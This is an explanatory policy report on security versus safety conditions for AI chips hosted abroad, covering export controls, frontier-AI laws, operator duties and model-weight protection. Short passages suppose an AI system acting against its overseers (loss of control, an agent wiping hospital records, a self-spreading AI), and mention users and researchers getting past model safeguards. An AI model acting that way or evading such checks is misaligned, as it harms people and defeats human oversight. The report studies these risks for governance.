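# Security and safety conditions on hosted AI compute: where they overlap and where they part

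## What hosted AI compute is and who sets conditions on it

Compute hosting means running large stocks of AI chips in data centres in one country for companies based in another, mostly cloud providers and AI developers. The host state is the country where the data centre stands. The home state is the country where the chip supplier, cloud company or developer is based, usually the United States. Either state can set conditions, meaning requirements in a licence, contract, permit or law that the facility or its users must meet. Some conditions serve security, by keeping adversaries from stealing or using the technology. Others serve safety, by keeping AI systems from causing serious harm, whoever runs them. How far a condition written for security also serves safety is an open question.

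Few countries host AI chips at any scale. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that researchers counted 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, interconnected data centres. Only 132 of them had AI accelerators, the specialised chips that AI work needs. Those regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training models.

Even fewer countries supply the companies that run the chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, with a recorded value of $360 billion. US companies operated 18% of the projects by number but 48% by value, and 56% by value among projects with a reported AI use. Companies from the host country operated 11% by value. These figures are rough because data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, public information on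 China is thin, and projects with no identifiable operator made up 36% of the value. Every AI project whose chips were on record used US-designed ones.

### From chip supplier to end user

The chip supplier designs and sells the accelerators. The operator installs them in a data centre with power, cooling and network links, and runs the site or rents out its computing power. A customer is anyone who rents that computing power, either directly or through a reseller that buys capacity in bulk and rents it out in smaller amounts. A developer trains an AI model and decides how to release it. Developers are often customers, though some own their data centres or have close ties to one operator. The end user is the person or business that uses the AI service, for instance by typing a question into a chatbot, and normally has no dealings with the operator.

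Who is in the chain depends on how the developer releases the model. With a closed model, the developer keeps the model weights secret and sells access to the model on machines it controls. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run and alter it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on any hardware they choose and train it further. Once the weights are public, the developer is in effect out of the chain, because a customer can rent chips and run the model without the developer knowing. According to Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, the most capable models were all closed as of July 2026, although several good open-weight models existed.

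The operator usually deals with every party except the end user. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposed that governments use operators as regulatory intermediaries, much as they use banks to combat money laundering. An operator can secure the infrastructure, keep records of who used it, verify customers and some of their activities, and cut off those who break the rules. It already holds billing information and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. From these it can probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or serving a finished one, and measure how much computing either used. To find out what data a model learned from or which tests the developer ran, it would need access to the customer's code and data. Heim and colleagues also stress that an operator cannot secure a model alone, because a careless developer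 can undo the operator's protections.

### What each state can demand

International law gives the two states different grounds for making demands. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct on its soil, so the host state has a claim on any data centre within its borders. The nationality principle lets a state regulate its own people and companies even abroad, so the United States has a claim on a data centre that a US company runs in Malaysia or Norway. Richardson and colleagues estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the United States has a claim on under both principles. About 54% is in the United States, and if US companies run 48% of the rest, the total is 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or roughly 76%. The estimate uses investment value as a stand-in for computing capacity, and it may be too high because so little is public about Chinese data centres. How much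 control a legal claim gives a state depends on enforcement power, the company's cooperation and agreements between the governments.

| Party | What the home state can demand | What the host state can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | An export licence, with conditions on the buyer and the buyer's customers | Little, if the supplier has no business there |
| Operator | Compliance with the licence; obedience to home law abroad, if it is a home-state company | Permits and operating licences; disclosure of data or changes to operations |
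| Developer | Compliance with safety laws on AI models | Compliance with its own laws, where the developer offers the model on its market |
| Customer | Identity checks and exclusions, which the operator carries out | The same, plus direct authority over local companies |
| End user | Very little directly; most demands pass through the operator or developer | Obedience to ordinary law, if the user is a resident |

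A US rule of January 2026 on chip sales to China and Macau, published in the Federal Register, lets the home state set conditions that affect the buyer's customers as well as the buyer. The company that receives the chips must screen its customers and block unauthorised remote access, and the licence applicant must list remote users from eight places, including China and Russia. For host states, Telecompaper's *Singapore proposes licensing regime for major data centres and cloud providers* describes a draft law that would require large operators to hold a licence and meet resilience and incident-reporting duties.

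A host state may also act on the home state's concerns. CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Malaysia advised data centre operators not to host, lease space to or serve seven companies that the US had blacklisted.

Host states also have leverage. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) points out that local law may compel a company to disclose data or change its operations, even in a closely allied country. It adds that data centres are expensive to relocate, so a host state's bargaining power may grow once one is built. How much this matters depends on who operates the facility, what runs on it and how closely the two governments' aims align.

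### Security and safety

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, separate the two terms by intent. They define AI safety as concerning unintended harm from an AI system, and AI security as concerning resistance to intentional attack. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the text, will reveal damage caused by noise, but someone who changes the message on purpose can compute a new checksum to match. Protecting against a deliberate attacker requires a code that depends on a secret key. Rescorla describes much the same convention and warns that the distinction can blur.

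Policy documents often use "safety" more broadly. The International AI Safety Report of 2025, as Lin and colleagues note, also counts preventing malicious use as safety. The broader sense suits hosting conditions better, because a government wants to prevent a mass-casualty event whether a terrorist or a malfunction would cause it. A security condition, then, is meant to stop a deliberate adversary from stealing, sabotaging or exploiting chips, models or data. A safety condition is meant to prevent serious harm from an AI system whatever the cause, including misuse, malfunction and loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it in ways they cannot readily stop.

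Some events are clearly security failures or clearly safety failures. Brookings reports that Iranian drone strikes damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres in the Middle East in March 2026. This was a security failure, and no AI system was at fault. If an AI agent wiped a hospital's records while carrying out a routine instruction, that would be a safety failure with no adversary involved.

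Misuse is both a security and a safety problem. Suppose a criminal group rents chips under a false company name, runs an open-weight model on them and uses it to break into hospital networks. This is a security matter because an adversary has exploited the data centre, and a safety matter because an AI system has helped to cause serious harm. Both concerns also arise if a user words requests to get past a closed model's safeguards and obtains help with a biological weapon, since the user has attacked the model and the model has contributed to a grave danger. A rule aimed at either security or safety could have prevented both events, but only if it applied to the people involved. Security rules tend to single out adversaries by who they are, for example by the country of a parent company, so they can miss criminals and weapon-makers who have no tie to a hostile state.

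In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a name with neither "safety" nor "security" in it. The new names are a poor guide to the work, since some of the UK's safety projects, such as preventing AI-made child abuse images, appeared to continue. Axios' *Untangling safety from AI security is tough, experts say* found that specialists agreed security meant protecting models from outside threats but disagreed about safety. Some limited it to reliable operation, while others included deepfakes and biased decisions.

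### Two families of rules

The first family is US export controls on advanced chips, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They require a licence for many shipments and let BIS attach conditions. For years they applied mostly to physical chips. In 2009, BIS took the position that renting out computing power was not subject to export controls, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent one in a third country.

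BIS narrowed that opening on November 19, 2026, with a rule that it says is meant to prevent companies from getting round chip restrictions through remote access to data centres in third countries (BIS, 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of chip power, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers used.

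The rule also applies when a data centre changes its use after the chips have arrived, even if the company now holding them took no part in the original sale. Operators that already serve such companies above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence or risk future export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying US-headquartered companies, subject to reporting. It deletes the export classification for model weights that the Biden administration created in January 2025, so the family now covers chips and access to them more than the models that run on them.

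The second family consists of safety rules for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Kodama and Chen (2026), in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, summarise who falls under them:

- The safety requirements of the EU AI Act apply to companies that have used at least 10^25 computing operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the European AI Office grants a waiver. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed it. Meta did not, and has to show compliance by other means.
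- California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue face stricter duties.
- New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is broadly similar to the California law but demands faster incident reports.

Illinois joined them in July 2026. Its law follows those of California and New York and covers the largest AI models, with annual revenue above $500 million (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Large AI companies must write plans for reducing risk and undergo independent audits every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026).

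Export licences and safety rules mostly bind different parties. Export licences bind whoever ships, holds or operates the chips, and depend on who will receive the computing power. Safety rules bind mainly the developer, and depend on the size of the training run, the developer's revenue and the market in which it offers the model. The two overlap somewhat, since the safety rules include some duties to protect model weights, and a company such as Google, which both rents out chips and trains models, is subject to both. But a company that only operates a data centre has few duties under the safety rules, and one that only trains models on rented chips has few under the export rules. Neither set of rules was written for the host state, so a host state that wants an operator to do something for safety will often have to require it in its own licence or contract.

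### Five shared requirements and an example

Five kinds of requirement could serve both security and safety. Model-weight protection keeps outsiders from copying a trained model. Insider controls limit what employees, contractors and AI systems with access to the facility can do there. Customer identity checks establish who is renting the chips and who owns that customer. Misuse monitoring checks for signs that someone is using the chips or a model to cause harm. Incident reporting requires a company to tell an authority when something has gone wrong.

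A hypothetical facility illustrates who would be subject to such requirements. A US cloud company operates it in a middle-sized country, and it holds 35,000 advanced chips. If each chip has a TPP of 16,000, roughly that of Nvidia's H100, the facility's total TPP is 560 million. The 12 million threshold in the US rule is then equivalent to 750 chips, about 2% of the facility's total. The host state controls the permits and the grid connection, has no law on frontier models, and has not yet decided which conditions to set.

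The facility has three customers. The largest is a US frontier developer, which uses most of the chips to serve a closed model to users in many countries. It falls under the California law and, because it offers the model in Europe, the EU AI Act. The host state could learn a good deal about the developer from the documents those laws require it to produce.

The second customer is a local start-up that adapts an open-weight model for businesses in the region. Its revenue is small and its own training runs stay far below 10^25 operations, so the frontier-AI laws place few if any duties on it. The model's original developer is on another continent and does not know the start-up exists. The host state has full legal authority over the start-up but has not yet made any rules for it.

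The third is a research group that rents a few hundred chips through a reseller. The operator's contract is with the reseller, whose name appears on the bills. Unless someone asks, neither the operator nor either government knows who the group is, who funds it or what it runs.

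## Three views of how far security and safety conditions coincide

The host state in the example has three choices, which match three views of how far security and safety coincide. It could copy its conditions from the US export rules and add nothing. It could copy them and add conditions on what its customers' models do. Or it could decide that some of the rules would hinder oversight, and change those before copying them.

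The sufficiency view is that good security conditions deliver most of the safety benefit that hosting conditions can deliver. The supplement view is that security conditions are necessary, but a state must add separate safety conditions. The conflict view is that some security conditions make safety oversight harder or serve other ends. No writer discussed here sets out any of these views in full for compute hosting, so the versions below are reconstructions. Their premises draw on named writers, but most of these writers hold only one or two of the premises, and some would reject the conclusion.

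### The sufficiency view

1. Security and safety conditions protect the same assets, above all model weights and large stocks of advanced chips.
2. Both kinds of condition act at the same choke points, the chip supplier and the operator.
3. Security rules already have licences and penalties behind them.
4. Governments accept security rules where they refuse safety rules.
5. Once the assets are secure, the dangers that remain are either small or out of reach of any hosting condition.

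Therefore, good security conditions deliver most of the safety benefit that hosting conditions can deliver.

Model weights are the clearest case of a shared asset. The developer of a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests and cut off users who abuse it. As a speaker explains in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a thief who copies the weights can remove that training, and the developer loses control over who uses the model. Measures that keep spies out therefore also preserve these safeguards. Chips are also a shared asset, because a frontier model needs so many of them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal for worldwide control of AI chips, endorses export controls on safety grounds because they operate at the border and so can stop a dangerous build-up of computing power before it happens.

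Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that if the United States becomes the world's main AI provider, it can set acceptable-use policies, security requirements and monitoring protocols. A safety regulator would also want the acceptable-use policies and monitoring protocols. The two fields overlap in practice too. Axios reports that researchers and ethical hackers already include safety concerns in their security testing.

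Export control also gives a government a working system of permissions. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* describes the US Data Center Validated End-User programme, under which pre-approved operators may receive advanced chips if they follow strict compliance measures. In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research organisation, recommends a security standard for AI data centres, partly so that governments can write it into export and procurement requirements. A host state that wanted its own safety regime would have to pass a law, hire staff and find a penalty that would matter to a large foreign company.

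However, a licence system does not by itself make it possible to check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists three abilities that export controls rely on but do not provide: verifying who uses a chip and for what after the sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping barred parties from renting equivalent computing power or combining weaker chips.

The political premise looked strongest in 2025. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, notes that the G7's statement on AI that year never uses the word "safety". He also reports that the renamed US institute took on the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". Washington may therefore resist a host state's safety conditions on a US cloud company when it would not resist a security condition. *Aligning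 AI Safety Projects with a Republican Administration*, a forum post written before the change of government, predicted that national security interests would dominate any US regulation of AI. The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* likewise treats security as the dominant frame after the administration's turn away from safety.

There are two reasons to doubt that this will last. The first is that US states have kept passing safety laws, most recently Illinois in July 2026. The second, which Leicht gives in *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This*, is that a change of label may not fool anyone.

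Leicht imagines "Paul, head of AI security" asking Congress to limit open-source models and warning about loss of control. People soon notice that Paul resembles "Saul, head of AI safety", and Leicht thinks Paul would then need a very good explanation of the difference.

The conclusion depends most on the fifth premise, which none of these writers defends. Brundage, in *Why Security Comes First*, comes closest to the sufficiency view, but he argues that security should take priority, not that it is sufficient. He writes that a government cannot ensure good safety practices if it does not know whom to talk to. He adds that companies will protect too little unless someone pressures them, because they do not bear the full cost of a theft and guarding against one may slow them down. Both arguments are compatible with wanting safety rules afterwards.

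A defender could still argue for the fifth premise. Operators cannot see their customers' code, and a middle-sized host state may have nobody able to test a frontier model. The largest customer in the example already answers to California and the EU for its model's safety, so more testing by the host state might add little. This argument is weaker for the local start-up, to which those laws hardly apply.

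### Looser export limits in return for built-in safeguards

One way to make security rules achieve more is to build safeguards into chips and relax export limits for the chips that have them. The United States has tried a similar exchange, with conditions for governments rather than for the chips themselves. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, since rescinded, encouraged other governments to adopt US technology standards and protections in exchange for US chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

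*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that the US government worries mainly about particular uses of chips by entities in China and a handful of other countries, but has also restricted exports to several more countries for fear that chips there would reach those entities. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) says that a chip that could prove its location would weaken the case for such wide restrictions. It adds that hardware mechanisms could also support reports to governments on AI development, which would be a safety use.

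Burga's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* sets out the exchange in enough detail to draft the rule. He starts from an exception in the January 2025 rule that let each company in a partly restricted country receive about 1,700 H100-equivalent chips a year without a licence. The exception had no country-wide cap, so a smuggler could set up several shell companies and claim an allowance for each. Burga proposes cutting the allowance to 200 chips (3.2 million TPP) in less trusted countries and keeping the full 1,700 (26.9 million TPP) for chips with a "high security" certificate.

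To earn the certificate, an exporter would have to show that the chip does at least one of two things:

- It lets the exporter and BIS check regularly that nobody has moved it to a forbidden destination.
- It becomes much less useful for forbidden activities, especially training AI models with military uses.

In either case, tampering would have to be difficult or leave traces. For the location check, a secure server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. A quick reply shows that the chip is within tens or hundreds of miles of the server, without revealing what it is computing. An owner could take the chip offline, but the authorities would notice that it had stopped replying. Burga thinks it would be very difficult to fake the location of many chips.

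He also answers the objection that the scheme would weaken export controls. The only change would be a tighter limit on chips without the certificate, so controls would be no looser than before even if someone defeated the safeguards. He would not offer the exchange to China or Russia, because a determined state might get around the safeguards. He also would not require the safeguards on every exported chip, since many of them still need years of research. He cites as a precedent a 2016 decision by BIS to exempt sensitive data from export restrictions if the owner encrypts it to a strict standard. All the major US cloud companies now offer services that meet that standard.

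The rule that Burga wanted to amend no longer exists, although four of the five countries singled out in November 2026 were on his list of less trusted destinations. His exception would also have been too small for the example facility, whose 35,000 chips are about 20 times the higher allowance. The more important limitation for safety is that the certificate requires only one of the two features, so a chip verified to be still in Malaysia would qualify whatever its owner ran on it.

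*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) has a similar focus. It rates methods by how reliably they would detect three kinds of adversary: state-linked entities seeking restricted computing power, businesses that buy through shell companies, and brokers who sell to forbidden destinations. These categories do not include approved customers with dangerous models.

Some built-in safeguards would protect the home state against the host. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes chips that stop working if someone moves them without permission or tampers with them, or if their licence runs out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that chips could wipe their memory or disable themselves to guard against seizure by an untrusted jurisdiction. A host state that accepted such chips might obtain more of them but would give up some of the bargaining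 power that a finished data centre normally brings.

### The supplement view

1. Security conditions govern who can reach chips, models and data. They do not govern what an approved customer's model does.
2. A model in approved hands can still cause serious harm, through its users, through a malfunction or through loss of control.
3. To find out whether a model is likely to cause such harm, someone has to test it and judge the results against a stated level of acceptable risk.
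4. Security remains necessary, because a thief can remove the safeguards that a safety rule requires.

Therefore, a state needs security conditions and separate safety conditions.

The frontier developer in the example could install a new version of its model that gives a novice workable instructions for making a pathogen, without anyone breaking a security condition. The guards would be at their posts, the weights would be secure and every customer would be who it claims to be. Even strong advocates of security accept this limit. IAPS excludes decisions about developing and deploying models from its definition of data-centre security, though it calls those decisions important.

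Several proposals combine security and safety conditions. In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) suggests that the United States and its allies commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits, and keeping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. Export controls on chips and cloud computing would support the third. Governments would begin by testing models for dangerous capabilities before release, and would leave models without such capabilities to each member's ordinary law.

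Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, links access to chips more closely to safety regulation. An international agency would certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The regulation would develop from four duties on companies: to notify the government before a frontier training run, to describe their physical and cyber security, to report large data centres and large foreign cloud jobs, and to share the results of safety tests. Only the second is purely a security duty. Under this plan, the host state in the example would have to pass a law on frontier models before it could import more chips.

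#### Four roles for an operator

Heim and colleagues assign an operator tasks in four roles, and most of the tasks that go beyond security belong to the last two.

| Role | What the operator does | Does it go beyond security? | Feasibility in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Guards buildings, hardware and networks, and helps protect models and data from theft | No | Good enough against opportunists, but not against persistent experts with ample funds |
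| Record keeper | Keeps records of who used how much computing power | Partly: the records help investigators after any serious incident and show governments how AI is developing | High, since operators already keep many such records |
| Verifier | Checks customers' identities, the type and size of their jobs, and some properties of their models | Yes, apart from identity checks | Likely for identity and large jobs; impossible for details of a model without access to code or data |
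| Enforcer | Limits or withdraws computing power | Yes, when the reason is an unlicensed or dangerous model | High for cutting off an account; impossible for singling out a model without access to code or data |

An operator acting as a verifier might compare a customer's declared training run with the computing power the run used. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for riskier work. They also want operators to use common reporting standards, because a developer could otherwise split a training run among several of them. An operator acting as an enforcer could shut down an AI system that is spreading like a computer worm, or withhold chips until a developer proves it has notified the government.

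The proposal by Heim and colleagues extends from security to safety by covering domestic customers. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, called on operators to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues wanted operators to keep records on large domestic customers too, so that the government could find safety risks arising at home. That information would be unnecessary for a rule aimed only at foreign adversaries. The four roles they propose for operators are meant to complement rules on developers. The operator would not decide whether a model is safe enough, and someone else would still have to test it.

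#### How safe is safe enough?

A regulator can do little with a test that has no standard for passing. Khlaaf and Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, a paper from the AI Now Institute, that governments should set that standard as they did for nuclear power. A society first decides, through its democratic institutions, how much risk it will accept. Engineers then show that a given system stays within the limit. The risk analyst Chauncey Starr, for example, recommended limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

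Established safety engineering turns such limits into measurable requirements. A protective system may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed at the lowest of the four safety integrity levels, and no more than 0.01% at the highest. The developer then writes a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a defined setting.

Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI companies have taken over terms such as "safety case" while choosing their own limits. They also reject general tests of a model's capabilities as a substitute, because a model that passes them may still fail in a particular job. They therefore disagree with O'Keefe and Belfield, who rely on such tests. Khlaaf and Myers West write about military AI, so applying their argument to hosting extends it. The argument would suit the local start-up, whose customers use its model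 for specific tasks, better than the frontier developer, whose model has many uses in many countries.

### The conflict view

1. Security conditions rely on secrecy, while safety oversight relies on outsiders being able to examine a system.
2. Security conditions often sort countries and companies by nationality or alliance, which is a poor stand-in for how safely they behave.
3. Governments can use the conditions to gain commercial or geopolitical advantage.
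4. Once a government has presented an issue as a security matter, it can more easily justify exceptional measures and escape scrutiny.

Some security conditions make safety oversight harder or serve purposes other than safety, so improving security is not enough reason to count a condition as a gain for safety.

Khlaaf and Myers West describe two layers of secrecy in defence work. Companies conceal how they build their models, and military classification conceals how the armed forces use them, so independent experts cannot check claims about either. Civilian hosting can have a similar problem. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* reports that in November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised the export of 35,000 Nvidia processors to the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain. The approvals depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which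 the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish because investors need certainty. Outsiders would also have needed the text to judge whether the requirements did anything for safety.

The Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes a strategy of control that sorts countries by alliance. Its core would be a club of US allies, including the other Five Eyes intelligence partners and probably Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. India, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the UAE would stay outside because they are less aligned with US interests, have stronger ties to US adversaries and follow more transactional foreign policies. None of these reasons concerns how carefully a country's companies test or run their models. Sorting countries this way may still make sense for security, since a country close to an adversary may be a more likely route for theft.

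Some of the evidence that conditions can serve other ends comes from people who favour using them that way. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* calls for clear conditions to prevent diversion, theft and misuse, but also urges Washington to use the deals to win concessions and direct Gulf capital towards American priorities. Egan wants partnerships that draw undecided countries "more closely into the U.S. orbit" and make them less inclined to invest in alternatives. These other aims become a problem for safety only when they compete with it, for example if a government is lenient with an operator because it wants the investment.

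The fourth premise comes from securitisation, a theory of international relations. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* explains that someone who successfully labels an issue a security threat gains legitimacy for extraordinary measures. This works only if an audience accepts the portrayal, whether or not the threat is real. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* made a milder version of the point when it warned that the UK institute's name change reflected a potentially dangerous narrowing of focus.

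*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, suggests that better protection might also encourage companies and countries to race. If a rival can easily steal the best model, building it first brings only a short lead, so securing the weights would make winning more valuable. The author calls this merely plausible and does not conclude that weight security does more harm than good.

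### How each view answers its strongest rival

The hardest case for the view that security conditions are enough to ensure safety is an approved customer with a dangerous model. The best reply is that a government worried about security will examine what a model does. Leicht recounts in *Locked Down* that the US administration accepted the release of Anthropic's Fable 5 only after long negotiations. Anthropic had to explain and demonstrate its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests so that the model refuses them. The administration was acting on security concerns, but a safety regulator might have made the same demand.

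The reply stretches "security" to include testing a model's behaviour, which is what supporters of the supplement view want. It also works better for misuse than for malfunction, which involves no adversary. Leicht adds that the approach will never work for open-source models, such as the one the start-up adapts.

Supporters of the supplement view can use the sufficiency view's own premises to answer the objection that separate safety rules will never pass. If export licences are already backed by penalties, a government can write safety duties into those licences, much as Belfield would make chip imports depend on safety regulation. A host state can do the same with its permits. Whether the host state's duties survive the home state's objections will depend on how much each side needs the deal.

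The strongest answer to the conflict view is that a state can keep its security conditions and add openness where safety requires it. For example, a government can hide a building's floor plan and still publish a model's test results. Holders of the conflict view can reply that such additions do not help if those who grant access want secrecy. They can also cite O'Keefe, who favours joining safety to export controls but concedes that states may be tempted to treat their national champions leniently for the sake of security. Finally, they can draw on Egan, who emphasises American leadership but argues that unsafe AI development in any foreign country could harm the United States, so effective global standards should eventually include China.

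### Five questions of fact

Part of the disagreement is about governments' motives, which only the terms of actual agreements can reveal. The rest is about what the five shared requirements do in practice.

1. **Model-weight protection:** How much of the serious harm from AI would come from stolen weights, compared with models that developers serve or publish themselves? The larger the share from theft, the stronger the sufficiency view. If most of the danger comes from paying users or open-weight models, guarding the weights will prevent little of it.

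2. **Insider controls:** Do controls designed for spies and careless employees also restrain an AI system that has access to the facility? The sufficiency view needs limits on access and copying to work equally well on both. On the supplement view, an AI system may need tests and restrictions of its own.

3. **Customer identity checks:** Does knowing who a customer is, and who owns it, reveal a dangerous use? It might if most dangerous customers have ties to hostile states. If many are otherwise unremarkable, the operator will also have to ask what they are doing. Checks that turn away harmless customers because of their nationality, and admit dangerous ones, would support the conflict view.

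4. **Misuse monitoring:** Can an operator recognise misuse from what it can see, or does that take information only the developer has? The conflict view raises a further possibility, that measures to keep customers' data confidential will hide misuse from the operator as well.

5. **Incident reporting:** Would a report required for security reach an authority that can act on a safety failure, and reach it in time? A theft of weights would probably count as an incident under either kind of rule. A model that causes serious harm with no intruder involved might not trigger a security report at all, and a report that did exist might stay secret from the people responsible for safety.

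## Model-weight protection: what guarding against theft does for safety

Theft of a closed model creates a safety problem because the thief can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot monitor how people use the stolen copy, fix faults discovered later or withdraw it. For example, a stolen copy of Anthropic's Fable 5 or Mythos would have kept working after June 2026, when DW reports that the company had to pull both models over concerns that they could help hackers.

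A thief also avoids most of the cost of a model. RAND, a US research organisation, cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Running a finished model takes only computing power and knowledge of its architecture, or internal layout, which a thief might work out from the weights. RAND put the running cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The safeguards trained into the model would do little to stop a thief. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have got round the best current safeguards with simple modifications to the model.

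The amount of harm depends on the thief. An intelligence agency might keep its copy secret and use it to find software flaws or speed up its own AI research. A criminal group might sell access. If anyone publishes the weights, the model permanently becomes open-weight, without the precautions a developer can take before a planned release.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password guessing and bribery to armed break-ins and military takeover. It then estimated which attackers could carry out each one, and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by the strongest attackers that a system can probably stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

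| Level | Strongest attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack many targets at random | Multi-factor login, access records, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them, two independent layers of security |
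| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The steps between levels are large. SL2 does not account for insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. At the top of the scale, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public research, who spend years and up to $1 billion on it.

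RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. A government that writes "SL5" into a licence is therefore choosing a target whose meaning experts still dispute.

The scale also assumes that the attacker is mostly a foreign state trying to steal weights in secret, which fits hosted compute badly. RAND warns that companies will find it much harder to protect weights in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for cyber or physical operations on their own soil. For a US developer with weights in another country, the host state is a foreign power that also controls the police, the permits and the electricity. The developer's home state may want the weights protected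 against the host government, a condition that no host government is well placed to enforce.

RAND does not say which security level a given model needs, but some developers do. Google DeepMind's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), recommends level 2 for a model that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, though it concedes that a leak of such a model could be highly damaging. It also recommends level 2 for a model that could greatly assist cyberattacks. States might want to steal that model, but Google DeepMind argues that defenders could adapt and that stronger security would hinder innovation too much. The framework recommends level 4 for a model that could automate AI research.

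A system at level 2 on RAND's scale would not reliably stop a criminal syndicate, a disgruntled employee or a state. A host state worried about biological weapons might reasonably want stronger protection, whatever the developer has concluded about cost.

The framework adds that the whole field must adopt level 4 together. If three companies have equally dangerous models and one guards its weights poorly, thieves will target that one. A host state can impose its condition only on the copies within its borders, so the safety benefit depends partly on what other countries and companies do.

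### How the main controls work

The simplest control is to keep few copies of the weights. RAND recommends storing them all on a few constantly monitored systems with restricted access, because most other controls depend on knowing where the weights are. In the FAR.AI talk *Security*, however, the speaker says that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware, including laptops.

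But a company that serves a popular model has to run many copies of it. Suppose the frontier developer in the example facility has a model that takes up 1 terabyte. Nvidia's H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so one running copy needs at least 13 chips. If the developer used 30,000 of the facility's 35,000 chips for this model, it could run more than 2,000 copies. The weights therefore need protection inside the chips as well as in storage.

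Most employees who work with the weights need to use them but don't need to read or copy the file. At SL3, they work through software that lets them run or adjust the model but makes copying difficult. Some of RAND's experts insisted that a few dozen people at most should have authorised access, while others thought cutting the number that far was unnecessary or impractical.

#### Isolated enclaves

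Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated zones inside a larger network that has no connection to the outside world. Training, fine-tuning, running the model and studying its internal workings all take place inside an enclave. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed may run there, and nobody may write and run code interactively. Research experiments designed by an AI model run on confined machines elsewhere in the network.

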